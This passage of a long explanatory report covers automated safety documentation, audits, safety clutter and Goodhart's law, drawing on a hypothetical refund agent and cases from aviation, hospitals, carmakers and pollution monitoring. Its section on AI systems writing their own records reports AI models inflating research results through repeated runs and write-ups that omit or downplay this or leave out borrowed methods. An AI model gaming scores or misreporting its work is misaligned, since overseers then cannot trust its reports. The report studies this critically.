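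A sentence can link to a real record that doesn't support it. "The block stopped repeat refunds in November" might link to one refund that the block stopped, while ten others got through. "No refund exceeded $200" needs a link to a search of the whole month's refunds, along with the share of refunds that the data cover, because no single log entry can support it. No log entry can support Assumption B, that the safety case covers every way a refund can do serious harm. *Understanding* (2026) uses the term "tethering loss" for the risk that generated documents will be coherent but disconnected from how the system operates.

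Another remedy is a form that requires the words "no evidence" when the model finds none. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work Jack Clark describes in the newsletter *Import AI*, argue that a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty, because later users can't tell that the number is wrong. The report for November could read, "Repeat refunds, 20 to 30 November: no evidence, data feed down." A script should fill in this field where possible, since it can reliably detect a missing feed.

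Tetteh and colleagues use a similar approach for hazards. Their software lists every command each part of a system can give and creates four slots for each command, including one for failing to give it when it is needed. The model must either describe a hazard or explain why the slot doesn't apply. This prevents the model from silently skipping a slot, but the model can still fill one with a plausible excuse. If the model overlooked a command, the software won't create any slots for it.

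A form with a line for process validation would probably have helped Purolea, because an entry of "no evidence" would have prompted a question. But someone who knew the rules would have had to include that line.

### A second model as checker

The company could also have a second model check the first one's work. Suppose six of the 120 sentences in a monthly report are wrong, and the second model catches 80% of errors. On average, 1.2 wrong sentences would remain. But if four of the six errors come from reading "success" in the log as proof that the customer was owed the money, a second model that reads the log the same way will miss all four. Even if it catches 80% of the other errors, an average of 4.4 wrong sentences would remain.

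A model's assessment of another model's work can also differ sharply from a person's. Ikhwantri and colleagues trained one small model to judge whether evidence supports a claim and prompted another to do the same. They then asked the wildfire system's product owner and a larger model whether the verdicts were correct. In one version of the test, the product owner accepted 50% of the first model's verdicts and 17% of the second's. The larger model reversed that ranking, accepting 11% and 39%. The whole study covered only 60 verdicts, and the product owner co-authored the paper.

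The best of these small checkers got 21 of 24 verdicts right (88%) on records from an independent auditor, but a test this small is only weak evidence of its accuracy.

Fixed checks are more predictable, and Tetteh and colleagues rely mainly on these. Their tool searches for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links, and blocks PDF export and email until the report passes. An engineer can override the block by writing down a reason. The tool also logs a fingerprint of every instruction to the model and every reply. The researchers use a model as a judge only for cross-checking, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with their text-matching rules (a kappa of 0.39). Text-matching can also miss a claim that is specific and testable but false, as "The block prevents all repeat refunds on reopened orders" was in January.

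### Human sign-off and automation bias

Most proposals end with a person reading and signing the document. A manager who checks 20 of the 120 sentences at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the six errors, but will find only one on average. At three minutes a sentence, checking the whole report would take six hours, which may use up most of the time the model saved.

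Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and check it too little. Yu and colleagues list it among the risks of having models review safety cases. It can develop gradually. A manager whose checks have found nothing for several months may start checking only five sentences, which lowers the chance of finding an error to 23%, and the signature on the document won't show that the manager checked less.

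Requiring someone to approve the document doesn't solve this. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay on US agencies' use of these models, recommends designing the agencies' processes so that the review actually happens. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that experts inspect the source evidence before accepting a generated hazard or safeguard, and that they record their decision and reason. They also propose that the software flag weakly supported statements so that experts know where to look first. They have not yet evaluated this framework. Recording a reason helps only if the expert had one, and a busy manager could ask a model to write it.

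The refund company could make the report easier to check by keeping it short. It could also ask the payments team to write down the month's main problems before reading the model's draft. If the team lists customer complaints about reopened orders and the draft leaves them out, the team will notice the omission much more easily.

Haddon-Cave wanted the safety case to be an aid to thinking, and even a careful review of a model's draft may not replace what people learn by writing their own. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, points out that nobody can judge from the finished document how much insight engineers gained while producing it. He advises great caution in using generative AI for this work but doesn't reject it. A model seems least harmful when engineers write their own analysis first and then use the model to look for what they missed.

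### When an AI system writes its own record

The refund agent could write the incident report on its own double refund. This would be convenient, because it already has the conversation and the order history. But it would also select which facts about its own behavior to include.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time and asked them to invent a better method for training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

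Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate the results, and in one of them Fable 5 gave finding a better-scoring version of its model as the only reason for the repeats. Sol's write-up left the repeated runs out, while Fable 5's acknowledged them briefly, for some of the measures but not others. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

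Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. They note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The high-scoring runs really happened, so linking every sentence to a training run would not have exposed the problem. Readers needed to know how many other runs there had been.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the published method, which it apparently remembered from its training. It didn't mention the method in its account of the work, but the researchers saw that it had searched the code for the method's name.

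In both cases, the researchers relied on records of what the models had done as well as on the models' own reports. The refund company can do the same by checking the agent's account of an incident against the payment system's list of refunds and logs that the agent can't alter.

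## What studies of safety paperwork and audits found

People wrote misleading safety documents long before language models could, and researchers have studied how this happens. Most of their evidence comes from aircraft, building sites, hospitals and car factories, where staff filled in the forms themselves. These studies did not test documents generated from telemetry, so any lessons we draw from them about automated documents are inferences.

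### The hazard on the Nimrod's list

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case included the fatal hazard, but nobody had assessed it properly. Entry H73 covered a fire started by the hot-air duct igniting fuel.

Three organizations could have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73, which was both. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, finds that BAE misled its customer at handover meetings in 2004 by implying that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. A project team at the Ministry of Defence then dealt with the remaining hazards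 and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Baber, later said the explosion was graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refueling, and the aircraft had flown without permanent refueling equipment for roughly the first 20 of those years, until the manufacturer fitted it in about 1989.

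Software could have prevented some of these failures. If the first page had shown the share of open hazards, BAE would have found it harder to misrepresent the work. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the review, criticizes managers for not monitoring trends in fuel leaks or analyzing past duct failures. Software could have done both from maintenance records. When a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, it could have flagged H73 for urgent review. But it would have accepted the rating "Tolerable", and a chart of open hazards would have looked better on the day the team entered that rating.

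The British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, draws on the review. It warns that a safety case doesn't reduce risk unless people act on its findings. It also says that a spreadsheet of links to documents is an unexplained collection of evidence unless an argument connects the documents to a claim. Automation could make this problem worse, because it can fill such a spreadsheet in minutes. The manual says the argument is better built by a team that includes operators and maintainers than by a single expert in safety-case software.

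### Probative blindness

Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people unwarranted reassurance. The people involved may be sincere. The Nimrod project team, for example, took comfort from the approval of an adviser who hadn't read the reports.

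Rae and Alexander identified historical cases and discussed their characteristics and causes. This method can show that the problem exists and help people recognize it, but it can't show how common it is, because when a useless check reassures people about a system that happens to be safe, there is no accident to investigate.

Automation doesn't remove probative blindness, and it can make the false reassurance stronger. In January, the refund company's nightly test, which never tried a reopened order, passed about 12 times in a row before the indicator crossed its threshold. Twelve passes look more convincing than one, but none of them could have revealed the fault with reopened orders. An engineer testing by hand might eventually have tried a different order.

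### Documents that let work begin

Many organizations don't allow work to start until somebody has written a plan or a risk assessment. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call a document that meets this kind of requirement an "enabling device". The document may also help control the risk, but work can start even if it doesn't.

They argue that such documents become dangerous when their value is mostly symbolic. Writing an assumption down makes it seem more real. A plan can satisfy people's need to solve a problem without solving it, and managers may focus on the plan instead of the problem. Their paper is theoretical. It explains how paperwork could increase risk but doesn't measure how often it does.

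Kroll and colleagues describe a case with some of these features. To win approval for a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8, Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Generators make enabling devices much faster to produce. Suppose the refund company requires a residual-risk statement before anyone can raise the agent's $200 limit. An engineer who needs two days to write it has two days to notice that a $500 refund would attract more fraud. A generator can write the statement in a minute, and it will satisfy the company's rule even if nobody has considered that risk.

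The company could change the rule so that the payment system blocks a higher limit until the current release has passed a particular test. Raising the limit would then depend on a test result instead of the existence of a document. Software can enforce this rule even when everyone is in a hurry, but someone still has to choose a test that would fail if the higher limit were unsafe.

### Safety clutter

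Safety clutter consists of procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. It has three main sources. Duplication occurs when people have to enter the same information on several forms. Generalization occurs when an organization applies a rule written for one dangerous job to jobs that don't have the same danger. Over-specification occurs when an organization requires more detail or steps than the work needs.

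Clutter accumulates because organizations find it easier to add a safety activity than to remove one. After an incident, managers have an obvious reason to introduce a form. They rarely have such a reason to remove one, and a manager who does remove one may be blamed for the next accident.

A 2026 study by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues examined safety clutter in North American construction. According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, they held three focus groups with 29 safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing work on 11 building sites. One participant reported spending more than 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms. A supervisor described a crew that heard the same hazard information for the same task in three meetings on one day.

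The researchers concluded that whether an activity is clutter depends on how people carry it out, so the same inspection can be valuable at one company and wasteful at another. They distinguished activities a company could redesign from those that have little value in any form, such as using the total injury rate to judge the risk of serious injuries. The study did not establish that clutter causes injuries or deaths. An electrician told the researchers that the paperwork did nothing for safety, but a worker may not see every way other people use a form.

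Automation affects the three sources differently. It can remove much of the work of duplication, because software can enter the same facts in several forms, but readers still receive all the copies. Generalization probably gets worse. When staff had to write each risk assessment, they had a reason to object to writing one for a harmless system, but a generator can apply the same template to every system the company owns. Over-specification also gets easier, since filling in another 20 fields takes almost no extra work.

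Generating reports automatically doesn't reduce the time it takes to read them. Suppose a safety engineer used to spend 20 hours a month writing a ten-page report, which a manager read in 20 minutes. The company replaces it with 12 generated reports of 40 pages each. Writing them takes almost no time, but at the manager's pace of two minutes a page, reading all 480 pages takes 16 hours. The manager will probably skim them and could easily miss the one page about reopened orders.

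Automating a form may also prevent useful complaints about it. The electrician objected to a form because it took time away from wiring. If software had filled it in, the electrician would have had no reason to object, and the company could have kept a useless form for years. The refund company should therefore ask who uses a form, and for which decision, before automating it. If nobody can answer, the company can save more time by abolishing the form.

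### What auditors look at

Power, an accounting professor, has argued since the 1990s that audits change the work they examine. In what he calls the "audit society", organizations prove their accountability by passing audits. To be auditable, they turn work into standard tasks that leave records, and those tasks can become extra work alongside the real work. This is a broad interpretation of how institutions have changed, and Power treats the strength of the effect in any particular organization as a question for research.

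He also describes how records can direct attention toward the wrong risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators and banks concentrated on documents about the financial strength of individual banks, assuming that the system was sound if each bank was. The documents contained much less about the danger that banks would bring one another down through their lending. Telemetry could mislead the refund company in the same way, since the company has precise daily figures for duplicate refunds and almost none for stolen accounts.

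Investigations of industrial accidents have criticized audits more directly. Allford notes in *The process safety audit* that criticism of auditing followed the 2005 disasters at the Texas City refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot. A railway safety consultant, whom Haddon-Cave quotes, told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

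Part of the reason may be that formal documents are easier to audit than practical knowledge. *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, a Norwegian case study by Bjelle and Sydnes, found that companies managed safety largely through the experience of the people doing the work. Auditors mainly examined formal documents and gathered evidence from higher levels of the organization.

*Audit masquerade*, a study by Hutchinson and his colleagues that he discussed on the podcast The Safety of Work, found that corrective actions after audits mostly fixed documents. For instance, if an auditor finds an unsigned risk assessment, the company can close the finding by having a manager sign it, without changing the hazard. Bateman, writing on the forum of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarizes the research as showing that audits weren't good at detecting the weak signals that precede disasters,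 and served more as a source of comfort.

A generator could close such findings even faster by filling in missing fields overnight, which would raise the company's audit score without any change to the agent. Software could also improve audits by checking all 300,000 tasks, instead of only a small sample of them, against the payment system's records. Which of these happens depends on whether auditors require a complete document or evidence about the refunds.

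### Ward audits in English hospitals

In *Opportunities to enhance ward audit*, Sykes, Thomson and colleagues (2021) studied how staff produce the numbers in monthly audits at four hospital organizations in England's National Health Service. They interviewed 32 staff, analyzed 44 documents and spent 25 hours observing. The audits measured things such as the share of patients' records that contained a completed nutrition assessment.

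At three of the organizations, staff copied the data from patients' notes, and the researchers found evidence that the results misrepresented the care. Staff expected punishment for poor scores, scores that failed to improve, or missing data. They were also short of time and not always sure how to collect the data. Managers looked into red and amber scores but did not check whether green ones were accurate, so staff had a reason to report green and false green scores were likely to go unnoticed.

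The audits also took time away from patients. At one site, five patient interviews and five reviews of notes took more than five hours. The auditors dealt with some problems immediately, such as when a patient needed help applying cream, but a patient in the opposite bed asked for help and did not get it. One matron told the researchers, "I honestly don't think that there would be an impact, directly, on patients" if the audits stopped. She thought the organization would lose evidence it could show to outsiders.

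The fourth organization extracted its data from electronic records. This prevents anyone from changing a number while copying it, but the study is too small to show how much that helps. Staff still write the electronic records, so fear of punishment could affect what they enter. Software doesn't make managers curious about green scores, but it could select some at random for a person to check against the patients' care.

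### Thirteen failures in the car industry

Carmakers and their suppliers exchange large amounts of documentation about parts, tests and inspections. Deka and Sarkar (2026), in *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*, used court and regulatory findings and companies' own admissions to collect 13 failures of this documentation that became public between 2012 and 2024.

Routine document checks uncovered none of the 13. Deka and Sarkar use "routine checks" to mean customers' reviews of suppliers' documents, acceptance of certificates, audits of management systems, and carmakers' own final sign-offs. Companies reported seven themselves, regulators and outsiders such as customers discovered two each, an internal investigation revealed one, and accidents revealed another.

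They sort the cases by what went wrong with the evidence. Automation would help with some types much more than others:

| What went wrong | Cases | Example | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invented or altered results | 4 | Takata gave carmakers false test reports on airbag inflators | Helps if test equipment sends results directly to a record the company can't edit |
| Results were real, but the method broke the rules | 5 | Toyota used an 1,800 kg barrier in a crash test that required 1,100 kg | Helps if software also records the test conditions and compares them with the rule |
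| Someone signed without authority | 2 | Uncertified inspectors approved cars at Nissan | Mostly removes the problem, unless people share logins |
| Customers accepted a supplier's false certificates | 1 | Kobe Steel rewrote inspection data for aluminum and copper | Spreads false data faster unless someone else tests the metal |
| The product behaved differently during tests | 1 | Volkswagen's software reduced emissions fully only when it detected a test | Leaves the problem in place without measurements on the road |

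Not all of these failures made cars more dangerous. Toyota's heavier barrier made the test harsher than the rules required. Suzuki measured driving resistance with a method regulators hadn't approved, but its later tests indicated that it hadn't overstated fuel economy. Takata's false reports, by contrast, concealed inflators that had ruptured during testing. A count of documentation failures combines cases that matter very differently to a driver.

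The Volkswagen case is the hardest for any document system because the test data were real and the records agreed with one another. Better signatures, hash chains or completeness checks would not have revealed a problem. University researchers raised the questions that led regulators to investigate, and the regulators then had to see how the cars behaved outside the official test.

### The failures that checks do catch

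The finding that routine checks detected none of the 13 is very weak evidence of how well the checks work. Suppose suppliers produced 1,300 false documents and routine checks caught 1,287 of them, or 99%. Customers would quietly reject those 1,287, and only the other 13 could become scandals. A researcher who collected the scandals would find that routine checks had caught none of them, just as if suppliers had produced only 13 false documents and the checks had missed them all.

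Deka and Sarkar call this problem censoring and note that failures caught when a customer receives a part usually appear only in private audits, if anywhere. They also list common reasons for rejecting suppliers' submissions, including unsigned forms, missing measurements and wrong versions of drawings. Checks evidently catch some errors, though these examples are mostly clerical.

Deka and Sarkar therefore go too far when they conclude that "the record indicts the verification layer". Their definition of routine checks also excludes regulators' tests and customers' own measurements, which account for several of the discoveries. They work for a company that develops software for processing compliance documents, so they have an interest in finding that existing checks fail. The cases do show that false or improper evidence can get through these checks for years. Mitsubishi, for example, used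 an unapproved test method from 1991 until 2016.

To measure how many problems a check misses, researchers need a list of problems found some other way. The US inspector general did this for harm to hospital patients. Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, did something similar for financial audits by starting with companies that went bankrupt. In three out of four cases, the audit report had not warned that the company might be unable to continue. This is a better basis for judging auditors than a collection of scandals, but it doesn't count companies that received a warning and survived. Some companies may also have failed because of events no auditor could have foreseen.

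The refund company can avoid part of the selection problem by recording the errors its checks catch as well as those they miss. Suppose reviewers correct 40 errors in generated reports in a year, and customers, finance staff or outside auditors later find another ten. The reviewers then caught at most 80% of the errors, because no one may have found some of them.

### Evidence that records and scrutiny help

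The best evidence in favor of audits comes from medicine. Sykes and colleagues cite a systematic review of randomized trials in which researchers measured clinical practice and reported the results to the people responsible. The typical improvement was 4.3 percentage points, and the middle half of results ranged from 0.5 to 16. This gain is modest, but it is a measured effect on care. The theories of clutter and enabling devices have no comparable measurement of the harm paperwork causes.

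The review also suggests that feedback works best when it comes repeatedly, from a supervisor or colleague, both in writing and in conversation, and with suggestions for improvement. It helps more when performance is poor to begin with. Software can easily send written results every week and suggest repairs, but a manager who replaces a conversation with an automatic email may lose some of the benefit.

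Evidence from whole industries is broader but weaker. *Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, credits mandatory safety management with transformative reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail. These industries also improved their equipment and training over the same decades, so this evidence can't show how much of the reduction came from the formal systems. The systems HSSIB describes include checks that the safeguards work and named senior managers who are accountable for safety, so it doesn't credit paperwork alone.

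Outside pressure also helped uncover some of the car industry's failures. In January 2024, after Daihatsu admitted falsifying tests, Japan's transport ministry ordered 85 companies to investigate their approval applications. By June, Toyota, Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki had reported irregularities. Deka and Sarkar count this as one self-reported case, but without the order the companies might not have looked, or might not have reported what they found. The ministry then inspected all five companies on site. Since April 2026, Japan's rules have also required tests on samples of production vehicles after approval, so regulators no longer depend only on the test results carmakers submit beforehand.

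## How indicators lose meaning when they become targets

Fear of punishment seems to have distorted the scores in the English ward audits that Sykes and colleagues studied. The same can happen to any number that managers use to reward or punish people. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A later wording is better known, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and both are called Goodhart's law. A generator can produce hundreds of indicators from telemetry with almost no extra work, and managers can attach a target to any of them.

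### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Any inexact measure includes some luck, so the best score usually reflects good luck as well. Suppose the refund company tries ten versions of the agent's instructions for a month each. Every version pays 20 unauthorized refunds a month, and the log records 12.6 of them on average. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten counts will usually be around nine. The company adopts that version and reports that incidents fell by almost 30%, but the count then returns to about 13. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable.

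Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. In ordinary months, a low count of unauthorized refunds probably means that the agent judges claims well. If engineers keep revising the agent to lower the count, they may end up with one that refuses nearly every refund, including those the company owes, even though the residual-risk statement for R-07 would look excellent.

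In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what used to make it informative. Suppose teams with complete risk registers have had fewer accidents, because careful engineers both fill in registers and build safer systems. The company notices the pattern and has a generator complete every register, which doesn't make the engineers any more careful.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A company that paid engineers for each incident they closed might likewise end up with a log full of trivial incidents.

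### A model of gaming

Suppose a large company has many teams, each with its own AI agent, and a generator gives every team a monthly safety score:

M = S + G

M is the score, S is the part that comes from real safety, and G is the part that comes from effort spent on the score itself. If S and G are independent, their variances add. The share of the variation in M that reflects safety is then

Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(G))

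The table sets Var(S) to 1. Its last column assumes that S and G both follow bell curves.

| Var(G) | Share of variation that reflects safety | Best estimate of S for a team scoring 2 points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.6 points above average |
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.4 |

Gaming distorts the ranking when teams inflate their scores by different amounts. If every team inflated its score by exactly three points, the variance in gaming, Var(G), would be zero and the ranking would be correct, though every score would be too high.

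Raising the stakes tends to increase these differences, because some people are better at gaming than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes a model in which people differ in both their natural behavior and how easily they can exaggerate it. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about their natural behavior. Showing the results to additional observers can also make them less informative for the people who already had them. Automatic reporting makes it effortless to email the scores to the board, the insurer and major customers, but doing so may make them less useful to the engineers.

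The model's weakest assumption is that S and G are independent. Teams have limited time, so work on the score may replace work on safety. Suppose Var(G) is 4 and the correlation between S and G is −0.5. The covariance between safety and the score is then

Var(S) + Cov(S, G) = 1 + (−0.5 × 1 × 2) = 0

A high score would no longer suggest a safe team. If the negative correlation were stronger, the teams with the highest scores would tend to be the least safe.

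The result also depends on how common extreme gaming is. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that pursuing a measure too hard may be useless or harmful, depending on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend this work in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* to cases where the gap and the goal are related. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap, selecting ever higher scores still improves the goal on average, although the score gradually stops distinguishing among the top performers. They call this benign. In another of their examples, very large gaps are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting the highest scores drives the goal toward its minimum.

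The model also takes S as fixed, although a target may persuade people to make the system safer.

### Regrading incidents

In a generated document, G can enter through the rules for severity. Suppose the refund company's log for one quarter contains 40 incidents, ten of them high-severity, and the head of payments has a target of fewer than five. The generator grades an incident as high if a customer loses $1,000 or more. Someone raises that limit to $2,000, which moves six incidents to "moderate":

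| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity incidents | 10 | 4 |
| Average loss in a high-severity incident | $2,600 | $5,000 |
| Moderate incidents | 30 | 36 |
| Average loss in a moderate incident | $200 | $333 |
| Customers' total losses | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The company has met its target, but customers' losses are unchanged. One clue is that the average incident in both grades now looks worse while the total stays the same. If the previous quarter was similar and the generator keeps that quarter's original grades, a chart will show high-severity incidents falling by 60%. The chart will correctly show no improvement if the generator applies the new rule to both quarters.

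Hospitals provide large-scale evidence, though they usually have a reason to grade patients as sicker. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, adjusts for illness when it judges how many patients return to a hospital after discharge, so the same number of returns looks better if the patients were sicker. In January 2011, Medicare let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found a large and abrupt rise in measured severity, especially at larger hospitals. This and other reforms improved predictions of who would return by only about 1%. Many of the added diagnoses may have been genuine, but anyone comparing 2010 with 2011 would have mistaken the effect of listing more diagnoses for a change in how sick patients were.

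Money may also affect the grades. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found that most of the 20 groups of admissions that brought hospitals the most money shifted toward the grade for major complications between 2012 and 2016. This shift was associated with at least $1.2 billion in extra payments, while risk-adjusted death rates were stable or improving. The reasons for the shift remain unclear, and hospitals were adopting electronic records at the same time. *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, however, found that price incentives had a very small effect on coding after controlling for patients' characteristics, and no effect in the last five years of data. The researchers wonder whether hospitals had already used up most of the opportunities to increase payments through coding.

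### Recording less

A company can also reduce its incident count by recording less. If the refund company cut coverage from 90% to 60% to save on storage, the expected number of correct alerts would fall from 12.6 to 8.4, even though the agent still paid 20 unauthorized refunds. Dividing by the number of recorded tasks corrects for this only if the missing tasks are typical.

Missing records sometimes differ greatly from the rest. US states monitor their own air and face expensive requirements if it is too dirty. Federal regulators usually let each monitor miss up to 25% of its required samples, and they ignore the missing days. In September 2013, a monitor in Jersey City stopped for 13 days during a huge traffic jam that officials had caused as political revenge. Federal investigators attributed the outage to an equipment malfunction.

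Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether that monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air. On days when the city issued a pollution alert, its sampling rate fell by 33%. They then tested 1,359 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to show a suspicious pattern if its county was already violating the standards.

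Federal officials suggested that local agencies might have been doing maintenance before the pollution arrived. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors still missed the peaks. They propose filling the gaps with estimates from monitors within 20 miles. They could do this for only 38.6% of the missing values, but it removes some of the benefit of switching a monitor off. The refund company could similarly use the bank's records to estimate bad refunds among unrecorded tasks, and print its coverage next to every count.

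### Tuning thresholds

Engineers often have good reasons to change an alert threshold. Of the refund generator's 283 monthly alerts, only 12.6 are real. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false alarms from 270 to 90 but lowers the detection rate from 70% to 50%. That leaves 99 alerts, nine of them real. Reviewers who read every alert will log nine incidents instead of 12 or 13, so the agent will seem to have improved. Reviewers with time for only 60 alerts will log five or six instead of about three, so the agent will seem to have got worse, although these reviewers are catching more real incidents. Running both thresholds on the same month's data would separate the effect of the new setting from any change in the agent.

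A threshold becomes suspect when people change it because they dislike the result. Kroll and colleagues describe an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that showed rising interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which helped trigger the run that brought it down.

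### Leaving the checks alone

An indicator can lose meaning even if its rules stay the same. If customers or the agent change their behavior, it may measure something that no longer matters much. For example, the refund company's count of repeat refunds could stay at one a month while the same customers collect store credit instead.

The closest parallel to telemetry is the electronic recording of truck drivers' working hours, which the US government began requiring in nearly all semi-trucks in December 2017. The government expected the recording devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue. According to a University of Arkansas summary of their study, Scott, Balthrop and Miller analyzed four million roadside inspections and compared smaller carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. After the rule took effect, carriers with a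 single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on hours, but 26% more violations for speeding, following too closely and other unsafe driving.

The rule requiring electronic logging devices in trucks made records of drivers' hours more reliable, so a safety document based only on data from the devices would have shown a great success. But crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen, possibly because drivers were trying to cover more miles in the hours they had left. Elking (2022) compared road deaths before and after the rule and found that it had failed to reduce them.

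### Emergency departments in New Zealand and England

In 2009, New Zealand's government set a target for 95% of emergency patients to leave the department within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) looked for gaming in six years of data from four hospitals. They also drew on 68 interviews with staff, who brought up gaming without being asked.

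One test used the last digit of recorded times. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have stayed exactly 360. At one hospital the share peaked at 24%, which suggests staff recorded some patients as leaving on time when they hadn't.

Another test compared the share of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit with the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. In 2009 the excess was negligible at three hospitals and small at the fourth. By 2012 it was about four percentage points at three of the four and more than eight at the other. This is weaker evidence, because staff may really have moved patients faster as the limit approached, sometimes into short-stay units that didn't count.

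Gaming grew after the hospitals had made the real improvements. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute it mainly to senior managers' strategies in the hospitals where it was worst, and they say a lack of independent checks on the recorded times made it possible. The refund company could run similar tests on its own documents. If it had to close incidents within 24 hours, a cluster of closures at 23 hours and 50 minutes would be worth investigating.

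England's experience is a reason not to simply abolish such targets. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studied the country's four-hour limit by examining how patients' times clustered around it. The limit distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them. It also shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14%. The paper found strongly suggestive evidence that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. In the model's terms, the target raised both G and S. If New Zealand's pattern is typical, a company might gain most by setting a target and then relaxing it once the real improvements slow.

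### How well the remedies work

Using several indicators helps if people can't easily game them all at once. When Var(S) is 1 and Var(G) is 4, safety accounts for only 20% of the variation in one indicator. If four such indicators are averaged and the gaming in each is independent, safety's share rises to 50%. But if one team games all four, and the correlation between any two gaming terms is 0.75, the share rises only to 24%. Four counts from the same incident log would therefore add little. The refund company would learn more by combining the log with customer complaints and the bank's records, which the payments team doesn't control. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining measures, but leave the method to future work.

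Changing the checks makes them harder to prepare for. Some US air monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that regulators publish in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. If the dates were random, polluters could not plan around them. However, replacing every check each month would hide any trend, so the company should keep a few fixed indicators and vary the rest. It can also plant faults at unannounced times.

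A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested separating measurement from reward. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

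The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported it. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy. Reports became much more accurate, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial tested these changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It remains the strongest evidence that better measurement can reduce harm as well as improve the record.

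Monitors can lose their independence, though. In 2016, China's central government took air monitoring stations away from city officials and hired six outside firms to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other contracts to the firm that monitored them. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%, and the increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After the contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite measurements didn't change. By a rough calculation, collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities where it occurred.

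The refund company could make the same mistake by hiring an outside firm to run its generator and letting the head of payments buy other services from that firm. It could forbid such purchases. Fisman and colleagues speculate that China's government didn't forbid them because a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding.

### Handwritten records decay too

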